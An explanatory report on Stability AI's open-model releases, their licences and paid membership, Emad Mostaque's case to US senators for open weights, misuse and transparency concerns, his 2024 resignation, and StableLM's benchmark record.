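# Emad Mostaque and Stability AI's Open Models, April 2023 to March 2024

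## What did Stability AI release under Mostaque, and on what terms?

Stability AI is a London company that builds generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound or video in response to a written request. Emad Mostaque founded it in 2019 and ran it as chief executive until March 2024. The company announced a $101 million funding round in 2022, according to VentureBeat (2023). It became known in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run at home. Stability AI (2023) told the US House of Representatives that it released Stable Diffusion together with research partners. From April 2023 to March 2024 the company released more models, which Mostaque presented as an open alternative to the closed models of larger companies.

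How open each model was depends on what people could obtain and what the licence let them do with it. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help, and can alter it. These numbers are also called parameters, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. A 7B model has seven billion of them. A base model has been trained on a broad mass of data but not yet adapted to a task. Fine-tuning adapts it through further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, which might turn a base language model into a chatbot or teach an image model one illustrator's style.

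An open-weights model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence allows afterwards. Open source is a stricter term, meaning that anyone may use, study, change and share the model for any purpose, including business. A non-profit called the Open Source Initiative maintains the definition that most programmers use. A model whose licence bans commercial use is therefore not open source, even if anyone can download it. Stability AI and the press both used the term loosely. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Video Diffusion* placed the new video model among the company's "open-source models", although its licence ruled out commercial use. VentureBeat's *Stability AI debuts Stable Video Diffusion models in research preview* reported both that the model was for research only and that the company had open-sourced it.

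### The main releases

| Release | Date | Type | What the public could obtain | Licence at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM | 19 April 2023 | Language model | Weights, in 3B and 7B sizes | Base models: CC BY-SA 4.0, commercial use allowed. Chat versions: CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, non-commercial |
| DeepFloyd IF | April 2023 | Image generator | Weights for two of its three stages | Research licence, non-commercial |
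| SDXL 0.9 | June 2023 | Image generator | Weights for researchers who applied; hosted use for others | Research licence, non-commercial |
| SDXL 1.0 | 26 July 2023 | Image generator | Weights and code | CreativeML OpenRAIL++-M, commercial use allowed, some uses forbidden |
| Stable Audio | 13 September 2023 | Music and sound generator | Use through a website, no weights | Free plan for personal use, paid plan for commercial use |
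| Stable Video Diffusion | 21 November 2023 | Video generator | Weights | Non-commercial licence |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 22 February 2024 | Image generator | A place on a waiting list | None, because there was nothing to license |

Smaller releases in between included the chatbot StableVicuna, the programming model StableCode, a faster version of SDXL called SDXL Turbo, and the small language model Stable LM Zephyr 3B.

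### What each licence allowed

SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases open-source language model* (2023) called StableLM "open-source" on the day it came out, which was close to right for the base models. Stability AI released them under CC BY-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows any use, including commercial use. The main conditions are that users credit the maker and publish any adapted version under the same licence. The label was not fully accurate because the company had only promised details of its training dataset "in due course", so at launch outsiders could study the finished weights but not the data used to train them.

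Stability AI released the chat versions under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which adds a ban on commercial use. It had fine-tuned them on five existing sets of conversations, including Stanford University's Alpaca, and said it was following Alpaca's own non-commercial licence. A business that wanted a StableLM chatbot therefore had to fine-tune the base model on its own data.

DeepFloyd IF, which came from a research lab inside Stability AI, had much narrower terms. Stability AI's *DeepFloyd License Agreement* grants rights "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". Researchers may copy, modify and share the software for those purposes. The license prohibits commercial and production use, military work, surveillance and biometric processing. The restrictions also cover "any data produced by the Software", including images, so a designer could not sell a poster made with the model, even after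 deleting the model.

Stability AI presented these terms as temporary, saying it intended to release a DeepFloyd IF model "fully open source at a future date" and inviting comments on the licence. Three years later, it had not done so. In April 2026 the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepFloyd* entry still listed the original research licence, which the Open Source Initiative had not approved, and no training code. Users still had to request the weights through Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models. DeepFloyd IF was also missing from the list of models that Stability AI licensed to its paying members in May 2024.

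With SDXL the company made a similar promise and kept it within weeks. Stability AI offered SDXL 0.9 to researchers for a limited feedback period, asked them to apply with an academic email address, and set mid-July as the target for an open release. Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* was stricter than the DeepFloyd terms in one respect, because it barred researchers from passing the weights to anyone else. In late July the company released the weights and source code to everyone, as described in Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0*. The licence file in the model's official repository, Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0* (2023), dates from 25 and 26 July.

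Stability AI released SDXL 1.0 under Hugging Face's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), which belongs to the same OpenRAIL family as the original Stable Diffusion's licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (Rombach and Esser, 2022). It lets people run, fine-tune and distribute the model, and sell access to it as an online service. The licensor claims no rights in the output. Users may not use the model to break the law, exploit minors, harass people, spread verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others, give medical advice, or make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes the model on, fine-tuned or not, must bind the next user to the same restrictions.

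OpenRAIL's list of forbidden uses means it isn't open source in the strict sense, which doesn't allow restrictions on use. The list makes little difference to an illustrator or a games company, but it rules out a firm that wants to interpret medical results. OpenRAIL's copyright licence is also perpetual and irrevocable, which turned out to matter later in the year. The licences for DeepFloyd IF, SDXL 0.9 and Stable Video Diffusion are all revocable.

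Stability AI launched Stable Audio as a website (Stability AI, 2023). It needed no model licence at first because nobody outside the company had the model. Users could make 20 tracks a month free for personal use, or pay $11.99 a month for 500 tracks of up to 90 seconds with a commercial licence, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI's Stable Audio generates high-quality audio from simple text input*. The limit for free tracks was 20 seconds according to the company's press release, but 45 seconds according to Stability AI's *Announcing Stable Audio, a product for music & sound generation*. DailyAI's *Stable Audio produces hi-fidelity AI-generated music* reported that anyone with an app or website of more than 100,000 users had to ask for an enterprise price. It also reported a promise to open-source a music model soon.

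Stability AI released a downloadable audio model, Stable Audio Open, in 2024, after Mostaque had left. Its first licence barred commercial use, so *Audio Generation Clear of Copyrights*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, declined to call it open source. Stability AI has since moved *Stable Audio Open 1.0* to the more generous Community License, described below.

Stability AI's *Stable Video Diffusion Non-Commercial Community License Agreement* (2023) allowed people to copy, share and modify the video model's weights "for purposes other than commercial or production use". Unlike the DeepFloyd licence, it did not extend this ban to the model's outputs, and it stated that outputs are not derivative works. This left some doubt about whether somebody could sell a clip they had made for fun, but little doubt that a studio could not use the model to make clips for sale. The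 company's guidance, quoted in TechRadar's *Generative AI could get more active*, was that the model was not meant "for real-world or commercial applications".

Stable Diffusion 3 was the last of the main releases and the least available. Stability AI announced it on 22 February 2024, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Stability AI announces early preview of Stable Diffusion 3 text-to-image model* (2024). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3* described a family of models from 800 million to 8 billion parameters, opened a waiting list and promised an open release to follow. Mostaque resigned a month later, before the weights were published. A two-billion-parameter version came out in mid-2024, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* offered it under what the company called an "open non-commercial license", with commercial terms on request.

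### The membership of December 2023

Before December 2023, Stability AI had not published a price for commercial use of Stable Video Diffusion. On 14 December it introduced the Stability AI Membership, a standard scheme with three tiers. The Non-Commercial tier was free and covered personal use and research. The Professional tier cost $20 a month and gave commercial rights to people who ran the models on their own machines. The Enterprise tier was for larger companies, and each customer negotiated its own price.

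The Decoder reported that the $20 tier was limited to customers with less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than one million active users. A start-up with no revenue could therefore be excluded because of its funding alone. Stability AI offered discounts on request to those who could not afford $20.

The free tier's licence, dated 6 December (Stability AI, 2023), excluded any production use. It also barred people from offering a model to others through a website or a programming interface, even if they had added substantial functions of their own. It did allow them to post the weights for others to download.

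For $20 a month, members could build the models into products and use them in their internal work. Stability AI's *FAQ for Non-Commercial and Professional Memberships* barred them from pre-installing a model on phones or computers for sale, and customers who received the weights inside a product might also need a membership. It also required members who cancelled to stop all commercial use when the billing period ended and withdraw any product containing a model. SDXL 1.0's OpenRAIL licence had been free and permanent.

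The membership scheme covered only what the company called its core models. Stability AI's *Core Models*, a list from May 2024, includes SDXL Turbo, Stable Video Diffusion and Stable LM Zephyr 3B. It omits SDXL 1.0 and the first StableLM, which stayed under their original licences. Mostaque had told VentureBeat that existing use would not change. The switch from free to paid therefore came between the models of summer 2023 and those of the following winter, and later releases kept the new terms. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Video 3D*, from March 2024, offered the weights for non-commercial use and directed businesses to the membership.

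Mostaque disputed that the company had become less open. He told VentureBeat that code and weights would remain available in every tier and that this was "similar to the Meta Llama model". Meta, the owner of Facebook, had released the language model Llama 2 in July 2023. The comparison is fair on access, since both companies let people download the weights under a licence they wrote themselves. AIPressRoom's *Stability AI announces paid membership for commercial use of its models*, a repost of a report by The Verge, pointed out that Llama 2 also falls short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The comparison is much weaker on price. Meta made Llama 2 free for commercial use, as Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported, so a ten-person firm paid Meta nothing and Stability AI $240 a year. That sum is small, but a developer who can charge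 a fee can also raise it or withdraw the offer, which an open-source licence is meant to prevent.

ETCentric's *Stability AI Is Offering Paid Membership for Commercial Users* (2023) described much discussion on Reddit about whether a programme with fees could count as open source. By the strict definition it could not, because businesses had to buy permission for commercial use. According to the Verge report, posters on the Stable Diffusion forum were also unsure whether "commercial use" meant running an image service or whether anyone who sold a picture would owe a fee. Schwartz (2023), in *Stability AI Launches Commercial Membership Tiers for Generative AI Model Access*, reported Mostaque's reply on X that the details were thin because the company was "trying to keep it simple". He probably added to the confusion by telling VentureBeat that new users would need a membership for non-commercial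 use, when anyone could still download the weights from Hugging Face.

The licence texts are clearer on this than the announcement was. Making pictures for sale is production use, so a studio that did it with SDXL Turbo on its own computers had to join. A studio that used SDXL 1.0 or the original Stable Diffusion owed nothing, because OpenRAIL still applied to those models. Many of those who were worried were probably using the OpenRAIL models.

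### The Community License and the terms in 2026

The $20 tier lasted less than seven months. When Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came out in mid-2024, users complained about its licence as well as its quality, and Stability AI's *License Update* conceded that the terms had "caused some confusion and concern". On 5 July 2024 the company replaced them with the Stability AI Community License, which makes research, personal and commercial use free for any person or organisation with less than $1 million in annual revenue. The company also promised not to cap the number of images users could make under the new licence.

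The licence (Stability AI, 2024) requires commercial users to register, and anyone who distributes a model or a product that uses one must display the words "Powered by Stability AI". All revenue counts towards the $1 million threshold, including that of companies under common ownership, even if none of it is related to the models. A business's licence ends on the day it passes that threshold, and it must then ask for an enterprise licence, which Stability AI may refuse. Unlike OpenRAIL, the licence also prohibits using the models, or anything they produce, to create or improve a foundation model other than Stability AI's own.

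Stability AI presented the change as a return to its "core open source principles". A Hugging Face user objected, in a post titled *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, that a revenue limit on commercial use plainly breaks those principles. The user is right by the definition of open source, but the 2024 terms were still better for a small business than the 2023 terms.

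These terms mostly still apply in 2026. The agreement that Stability AI (2024) keeps on its website is still dated 5 July 2024, and Stability AI's *Select a license* offers two options, a free Community licence below $1 million in revenue and an Enterprise licence above it. Pure research is free for organisations of any size. The models on offer include SDXL Turbo, the Stable Diffusion 3.5 family and Stable Audio 3.0. The terms for Stable Video Diffusion have changed the most since its launch, as the model card in Stability AI's *stable video diffusion img2vid xt* now lists commercial use among its intended purposes. Stability AI (2025) still uses some non-commercial licences and issued a new one in February 2025.

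### What a small studio could sell in January 2024

Suppose a design studio had $500,000 in yearly revenue, no outside investors and a few thousand customers. In January 2024, a month after the membership began, it wanted to sell work made with each of the main models. It would run the models on its own computers, except for Stable Audio, which it would use on the website.

| Model | Could the studio sell the work? | What it paid |
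|---|---|---|
| StableLM, base models | Yes | Nothing |
| StableLM, chat versions | No | No paid option |
| DeepFloyd IF | No, and the images themselves fell under the ban | No paid option |
| SDXL 0.9 | No, on the same grounds | No paid option |
| SDXL 1.0 | Yes, outside the forbidden uses | Nothing |
| Stable Audio | Yes, up to 500 tracks a month | $11.99 a month |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Yes, as a Professional member | $20 a month |
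| Stable Diffusion 3 | No, the company had not yet announced it | Nothing to buy |

The terms given here for Stable Video Diffusion are partly inferred. The list of core models dates from May 2024, but the December announcement already included video, and Stable Video Diffusion was the video model the company had released three weeks earlier.

The studio's total bill was $31.99 a month. If its revenue had been $2 million, it would have had to negotiate an enterprise price for the video model, but SDXL 1.0 and the StableLM base models would still have been free. If it had waited until July 2024 with its original revenue, the video model would have been free too.

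## Why did Mostaque say the models should be open?

Mostaque made his fullest case for open models on 13 May 2023, in a letter to two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which was about to question Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The official record of the hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), includes the letter. In a 13-page paper attached to the letter, Stability AI (2023) urged the senators to "vigorously promote openness in AI".

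### The argument to the Senate

Mostaque argued that the public should be able to check AI models because they would become the "backbone of our digital economy". If a developer publishes a model's weights and training data, researchers and regulators can measure how well it works, look for risks and bias, and develop fixes. With a closed model, they may have to rely on the developer's own account.

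A model's weights are harder to inspect than the code of Linux, the open-source operating system to which Mostaque compared open models. A programmer can read Linux's code line by line, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. The paper itself conceded that a model's outputs can be difficult to explain. Open weights do let researchers run a model thousands of times without asking permission, alter it and see what changes.

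The second premise was that organisations could adapt an open model without handing over private data. Mostaque's example was a bank that wants AI to help with customer support. The bank has to check that the model is reliable, train it on customer records without showing them to another company, and keep control of the result. With an open model, the bank can do all of this on its own computers.

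Some evidence suggests that people wanted to adapt the models. Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which its policy team sent to the US government in March 2024, counted the altered versions that outsiders had published on Hugging Face. For SDXL it found 2,036 versions by 1,417 developers, with about 916,000 downloads. For StableLM it found 258 versions, with under 19,000 downloads, while Meta's Llama models had more than 12,000 versions. By the company's own count, developers adapted its image models far more than its text models. The figures don't show how many of these developers were banks or hospitals with data to protect.

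Mostaque's third premise was that small models on ordinary hardware would make people less dependent on a handful of companies. The larger StableLM model had 7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, and he told the senators that it performed surprisingly well for its size. The policy team later wrote that models such as the 1.6-billion-parameter Stable LM 2 might reach nearly half of GPT-4's benchmark scores at about a thousandth of its size. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, so the size comparison relies on a guess.

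An open model makes its users less dependent on a supplier, but they still need somebody to pay for the next model. The policy team estimated that training a 70-billion-parameter language model from scratch would cost nearly $5 million in rented computing. Stability AI trained its models on computers from Amazon Web Services, one of the largest technology suppliers in the world.

As his last premise, Mostaque wrote that Stability AI's aim was practical tools for everyday tasks, "not a quest for godlike intelligence". This supports his other premises, because publishing a model is easier to defend if the model is only a modest tool. He also appealed to national interest, telling the senators that open models would keep the United States ahead and spread American values, although Stability AI was based in London.

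### How openness was supposed to make money

Mostaque presented openness to the press as both a principle and a business plan. Stability AI would give away base models, developers would build on them, and companies would then pay for custom and licensed versions. "Stable models are the lego", he said. The letter contained a milder version of this plan, in which adapting models for partners would help pay for open research.

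The plan's weakness is that anyone can sell the custom work. A bank that likes a free base model can hire Stability AI to fine-tune it, but it can also hire a competitor or use its own staff. Stability AI's main advantage was knowing its own models best. In December 2023 the company decided to charge businesses for using its newer models, which suggests that custom work was not bringing in enough money.

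### The limits he accepted, and the pause letter

Mostaque accepted that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards", and did not argue that every model should be open. He suggested security guidelines for developers whose models met defined criteria for serious risk. He also suggested that the government might encourage cloud companies to report when customers used their services for very large training runs. He gave no figures for the risk criteria or the size of the training runs.

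Governments later set computing thresholds for regulating models, which the policy team described in its 2024 comments. The European Union's AI Act placed extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶.

StableLM was far below both thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Stability AI described a dataset of 1.5 trillion tokens. If the 7B model had been trained on all of it once, that would have taken 6 × 7 billion × 1.5 trillion operations, or about 6 × 10²². This is roughly 1/160 of the European threshold and 1/1,600 of the American one.

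The company's other models were also well below the thresholds. The largest version of Stable Diffusion 3 took 5 × 10²² operations to train, according to the company's paper on the model. Its biggest language models, at about 70 billion parameters, were fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. Meta had trained that model on 2 trillion tokens, which works out at about 8 × 10²³ operations. A rule with a much lower threshold might have obliged Amazon to report some of Stability AI's training runs, but a report would not have stopped a release. The limits Mostaque offered would therefore have placed almost no restriction on his company in this period.

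By March 2024 the company had become warier of such limits. Its policy team called the thresholds "coarse proxies for risk" and said it was troubled by the prospect of a licensing system built on them. Instead, it asked officials to assess what a model could realistically do, how well existing safeguards worked, and what the public would lose if the model were closed.

Mostaque also signed another letter, which seems at first to conflict with his case for open models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter on 22 March 2023. It asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Four weeks later, Mostaque's company released StableLM. He told the senators that the letter had called for "greater caution", which understated its request for a pause.

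Releasing StableLM didn't conflict with the terms of the letter Mostaque signed. The model had a twenty-fifth of the parameters of GPT-3, the generation before GPT-4, so the pause would not have covered it. The pause would have covered OpenAI and perhaps a few other rivals, which made the letter easy for Stability AI's chief executive to sign, though that doesn't mean he was insincere.

The reasons behind the two positions are harder to reconcile. The pause letter's organisers feared that laboratories were racing to build systems they could not control. Mostaque told the senators that open models would lower barriers to entry and speed up innovation. More competitors and faster progress would probably bring systems beyond GPT-4 sooner. His views would be consistent if he expected open developers to stay well behind the leading laboratories, but he did not say so in his letter to the senators.

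### How much could outsiders inspect?

Mostaque argued for open datasets as well as open weights, because outsiders inspecting a model will struggle to find the source of its errors and biases if they don't know what data it was trained on.

Stability AI's record on this was mixed. By March 2024 the policy team could refer officials to technical papers on Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Audio and Stable LM 2, an early 2024 successor to StableLM. The team cited no paper for the first StableLM, although the company had promised to describe that model's dataset.

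*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University, is the best outside measure of Stability AI's transparency. It scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they had disclosed about their main model. Stability AI scored 47, well above the average of 37, and came fourth behind Meta (54), Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI scored 48 even though it had not published GPT-4's weights.

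On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stability AI earned both points for giving outsiders access to its training data, which only Hugging Face matched, and full marks for describing its training methods. It earned one point out of seven on risks and none out of five on safeguards built into the model, while OpenAI did much better on both. The index measures disclosure, not good behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explained that a company would get the point for admitting that it paid its workers too little to live on.

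That score was for Stable Diffusion 2, which came out in November 2022, before any of the releases covered here. A more relevant follow-up, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), used the same indicators to score 14 companies, and Stability AI chose Stable Video Diffusion as its main model. This time the companies submitted their own reports, often with new information, and the average score rose to 58. Stability AI scored close to the average.

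The company's score rose most on labour. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a later version of the same study, shows an increase from one point out of seven to all seven. It was the only company that both reported using outside workers to prepare data and disclosed what it paid them.

Stability AI scored worse on access to training data than it had in 2023. The 14 companies together earned only two of the 28 available points (7%). Both went to BigCode, a research collaboration involving Hugging Face, which got full marks on everything to do with how it built its model, so Stability AI must have lost the two points it held in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues linked the general decline to legal risk, because companies that reveal their data may face claims over copyrighted, private or illegal material in it. Outsiders could download the weights of Stable Video Diffusion but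 could not examine its training data. Mostaque had recommended both to the Senate.

Some other open developers have also disclosed little about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies with open weights higher on average than closed ones, but it gave the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba only 32 and 26 out of 100, even though both publish their weights. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies but not Stability AI.

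### Can an open model be made safe?

The main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault, block an abusive customer or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things. Users can also fine-tune the model to produce what the developer tried to prevent.

Mostaque had presented the wide availability of models as a benefit, but his letter evidently did not convince the senators who received it. Three weeks later they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the spread of Meta's LLaMA language model beyond the researchers it was meant for. According to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they objected that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight".

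Stability AI replied that several partial safeguards would together make misuse harder. Mostaque told the senators that the company removed unsafe images from its training data so that the model would never learn to make them. The company's licence banned unlawful and exploitative uses. It filtered what users generated on its own website and services, and could label images made there as AI-generated. The policy team later added invisible watermarks, which the company included by default in its published code.

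Most of these protections weaken or disappear when somebody runs the model at home. The filters and labels on the company's services don't apply there, and a user who can edit the code can delete the watermarking step. A licence gives the company grounds to sue someone it can identify, but it does little against an anonymous user. Filtering the training data is the strongest safeguard because its effect stays in the weights. It makes harmful images harder to produce unless somebody fine-tunes the model on the missing material.

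The filtering also came too late for the earliest models, because Stability AI could not add a filter to copies that people already had. Mostaque claimed to have filtered only the versions that Stability AI had developed alone. Brooks (2023), testifying to the Senate for the company that July, said it had taken over exclusive development of Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the policy team said this began with version 2.0. A research group in Munich had released version 1.0, and another company, Runway, had released version 1.5.

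The clearest evidence of harm concerns child sexual abuse imagery. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a research paper from October 2025, describes the arrival of open-source diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion, as "a significant step-change". People without technical skills could now misuse these models too. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that it had assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. It also warned that offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse, which harms those victims again.

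Videos have increased the fastest. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 3,443 in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and notes that many more open-source video models became available in that time. The charity cautions that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. They also combine the output of every generator, so they don't show how much came from SDXL or Stable Video Diffusion.

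The policy team conceded in 2024 that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse. It argued that Photoshop and WhatsApp have also helped to spread fakes and scams, and that governments punish the misuse without restricting the underlying software. The comparison is weaker for image generators, because faking a convincing photograph takes skill and time in Photoshop but only a one-sentence prompt with a generator. The team's point that closed models can also be misused is stronger, although the owners of those models can still intervene afterwards.

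The limits that Mostaque had accepted also don't cover this kind of abuse. He proposed extra safeguards for extremely powerful models, but an image model small enough to run on a home computer can do this damage, and it would fall below a threshold based on computing power. Since Mostaque left, Stability AI has published a report on its efforts to prevent misuse between April 2024 and April 2025, covering its image, video, audio and 3D models.

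### The resignation

Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board on 23 March 2024. The company said he was going to pursue decentralised AI, in which many people and organisations share control of the technology. Mostaque wrote on X that nobody would beat centralised AI with more centralised AI. This argument extends the letter's concern about dependence on a few firms. It also applies to Stability AI, which let anyone download most of its models but alone decided what to train, on which data and under what licence.

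In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that Coatue, a major investor, wanted Mostaque to step down. Days before Mostaque resigned, Forbes reported that Robin Rombach and other researchers behind the original Stable Diffusion had left. Mostaque replied on X that his shares still carried a majority of the votes and that he had chosen to step down. If he did hold a majority, the investors could not have voted him out, but they could still have refused to put in more money. His interest in decentralised AI fits what he had told the Senate a year earlier, but pressure from investors and the loss of senior researchers better explain the timing of his resignation.

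## Did StableLM perform as claimed?

The first StableLM models did not perform as claimed. In Stability AI's own later tests, the 7B model did worse than an earlier open model with well under half as many parameters. The company fixed it within four months, and the small models that followed were good for their size. Stability AI never released the much larger models it had announced.

### The launch and the first reactions

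Stability AI released StableLM on 19 April 2023 in 3B and 7B sizes, as an "Alpha", or early test version. It trained the models on a new dataset of 1.5 trillion tokens, which built on The Pile, an open text collection from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and was three times its size. The company credited the "richness" of this data for "surprisingly high performance in conversational and coding tasks", and said that models of 15B to 65B would follow. The README, Stability AI's *StableLM* (2023), listed 15B, 30B and 65B models as in progress and a 175B model, the size of GPT-3, as planned.

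The Decoder's *StableLM* noted that the company published no benchmark results to support its claims. Mostaque was more modest than the announcement, describing the models as "very alpha" in a quote published in Gizmodo's *The Makers of Stable Diffusion Now Have Their Own AI Language Model*. He also said on Twitter that he wanted to reach 3 trillion tokens eventually.

Anyone could try the 7B chat version on Hugging Face, and most early testers were unimpressed. Mashable (2023) got an answer that Trump supporters took control of the legislature on 6 January 2021, and found that the model did not recognise the rapper Tupac Shakur's name. Gizmodo relayed a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe that a user got from the model, which involved scooping out banana seeds. A commenter on Slashdot's *Stability AI Launches StableLM, an Open Source ChatGPT Alternative* asked who dies in *Avengers: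 Endgame*. The reply listed Captain America and Ant-Man twice each, left out Black Widow, who does die, and added a scientist called Squirrel-paws. The Star's *Stability AI launches ChatGPT rival, with some kinks to work out* (2023) reported that the model was meant for researchers and could falter on simple questions.

Some reactions were more favourable. In Weights & Biases' *Stability AI StableLM*, a user who tried an SAT maths question found that the model fell short but thought it did well for its size. Slashdot also quoted the technology site Ars Technica, which found in informal tests that StableLM 7B did better than Meta's "raw" LLaMA 7B but worse than GPT-3. The comparison with LLaMA probably favoured StableLM. Raw LLaMA is a base model, which continues a text instead of answering a question, and Ars Technica probably used StableLM's chat version. If so, it was mostly measuring the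 benefit of fine-tuning on conversations.

These testers each tried only a few prompts, but the company's own examples were not much better. Its README included a short Fibonacci program that stops with an error because it calls a function it never defines. To its credit, Stability AI also published some failures. In one puzzle, six gears stand in a row, each engaged with the next, and gear 3 turns clockwise. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so gear 1 turns clockwise and gear 6 anticlockwise. StableLM answered that gears 1 and 6 turn the same way because both are "numbered 1".

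Nine days after launching StableLM, Stability AI released another chatbot, StableVicuna, which it built on Vicuna rather than StableLM. Vicuna was a 13B chatbot that other developers had made from LLaMA, and Stability AI trained it further using ratings of its answers.

### The benchmark results

On 5 August 2023 the company released repaired versions of both models, called StableLM-Alpha v2. A later edition of the README, Stability AI's *StableLM* (2023), gives scores for the old and new versions on ten standard tests, covering areas including school science, everyday physical and social situations, reading comprehension and common misconceptions. The tests are "zero-shot", meaning that the model is given no worked examples. For most of them, the testing software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

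The average is the plain mean of the ten percentages. Guessing would score a little over 30, because many questions have only two or four options.

| Model | Average of ten tests | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Alpha-3B | 41.51 | 52.64 |
| StableLM-Alpha-7B | 44.60 | 50.12 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 51.34 | 58.25 |
| StableLM-Alpha-3B v2 | 54.46 | 62.12 |
| StableLM-Alpha-7B v2 | 58.50 | 68.82 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 60.91 | 69.61 |

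The first 7B model did barely better than guessing on Winogrande, one of the ten tests. Each question is a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it, along the lines of "The plant would not fit in the pot because the ___ was too small". A person sees at once that the answer is the pot. The model got 635 of the 1,267 questions right, or 50.12%, while guessing gives 50%. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, it scored 21.40%, which is below the 25% that guessing gives.

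The first models did beat every other model in the README's comparison on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular falsehoods. This is probably not a sign of quality, because a model that has learned little from human writing has also learned fewer human misconceptions.

The comparison with Llama 2 is fair even though Llama 2 came out three months after StableLM, because the original LLaMA 7B, from February 2023, scored about the same as Llama 2 7B on a similar set of tests in the README. The comparison with Pythia is more awkward for Stability AI, because EleutherAI had developed Pythia with the company's support and trained it on The Pile, which StableLM's dataset extended.

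The figures come from Stability AI, which had an interest in making the repair look good, but the testing software and the weights are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

### What went wrong

Soon after the launch, a commenter on the forum thread *Stability AI releases StableLM, an open-source ChatGPT* mentioned poor preliminary benchmarks and suspected the quality of the data. Stability AI came to much the same view, writing that the most effective changes in v2 were better data sources and a better mixture. It replaced its old collection of web pages with RefinedWeb and C4, two public collections of filtered web text, and raised the share of web text from 35% to 71%. The README does not explain why more web text helped. One likely reason is that The Pile contains a lot of academic papers, code and legal documents, while most of the tests cover everyday matters.

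The company also changed the architecture, adopting SwiGLU, a different formula for the calculations inside each layer. The first 7B model had 16 wide layers, according to Stability AI, and its replacement had 32 narrower ones and about a billion fewer parameters. Stability AI trained the replacement on shorter passages for the first trillion tokens and on longer ones for another 100 billion. Because it made all these changes together, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each one helped.

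Stability AI also trained the first models on much less text than its announcement suggested. The announcement gave only the size of the dataset, 1.5 trillion tokens, but the company trained both models on 800 billion tokens, as it disclosed in the README at launch. The 7B model actually has 7.9 billion parameters, so training it took about 3.8 × 10²² operations. A full pass through the dataset would have taken about 7.1 × 10²².

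Bad data or a fault in the training is a more likely cause of StableLM's poor results than stopping early. Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens, still did better than StableLM.

Stability AI has since revealed how much of the first dataset was web text and where some of it came from. But the later README still doesn't fully list the dataset's contents, and it no longer mentions the technical report promised at launch.

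### Smaller models, trained for longer

The next release, StableLM-3B-4E1T, came out on 29 September 2023 and was a better test of Mostaque's argument that small models on ordinary hardware can be useful. The "4E1T" in its name stands for four epochs, or passes, through one trillion tokens. The training data came from public collections, including RefinedWeb, parts of The Pile and a set of computer code.

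The design drew on two findings by other researchers. One was that training a model on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training it on new text. The other was an estimate that a 3B model trained on 2.85 trillion tokens could match a model of nearly 10B trained on the usual, much smaller amount of data for its size. The longer training costs more, but the developer pays for it once, and everyone who runs the smaller model saves memory and electricity. The 3B model took nearly twice as much computation to train as the first 7B model.

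The new 3B model averaged 66.93, but on a different set of nine tests, so this score can't be compared with the averages in the table. The choice of tests makes a large difference. The repaired 7B model scored 58.50 on the table's tests and 66.89 on the other set. On the six tests that both sets include and score the same way, which allow a direct comparison, the first 7B model averages 49.1, the new 3B model 66.2 and the original LLaMA 7B 68.0. In five months Stability AI had gone from a 7B model that could barely do some of the tests to a 3B model that nearly matched Meta's 7B.

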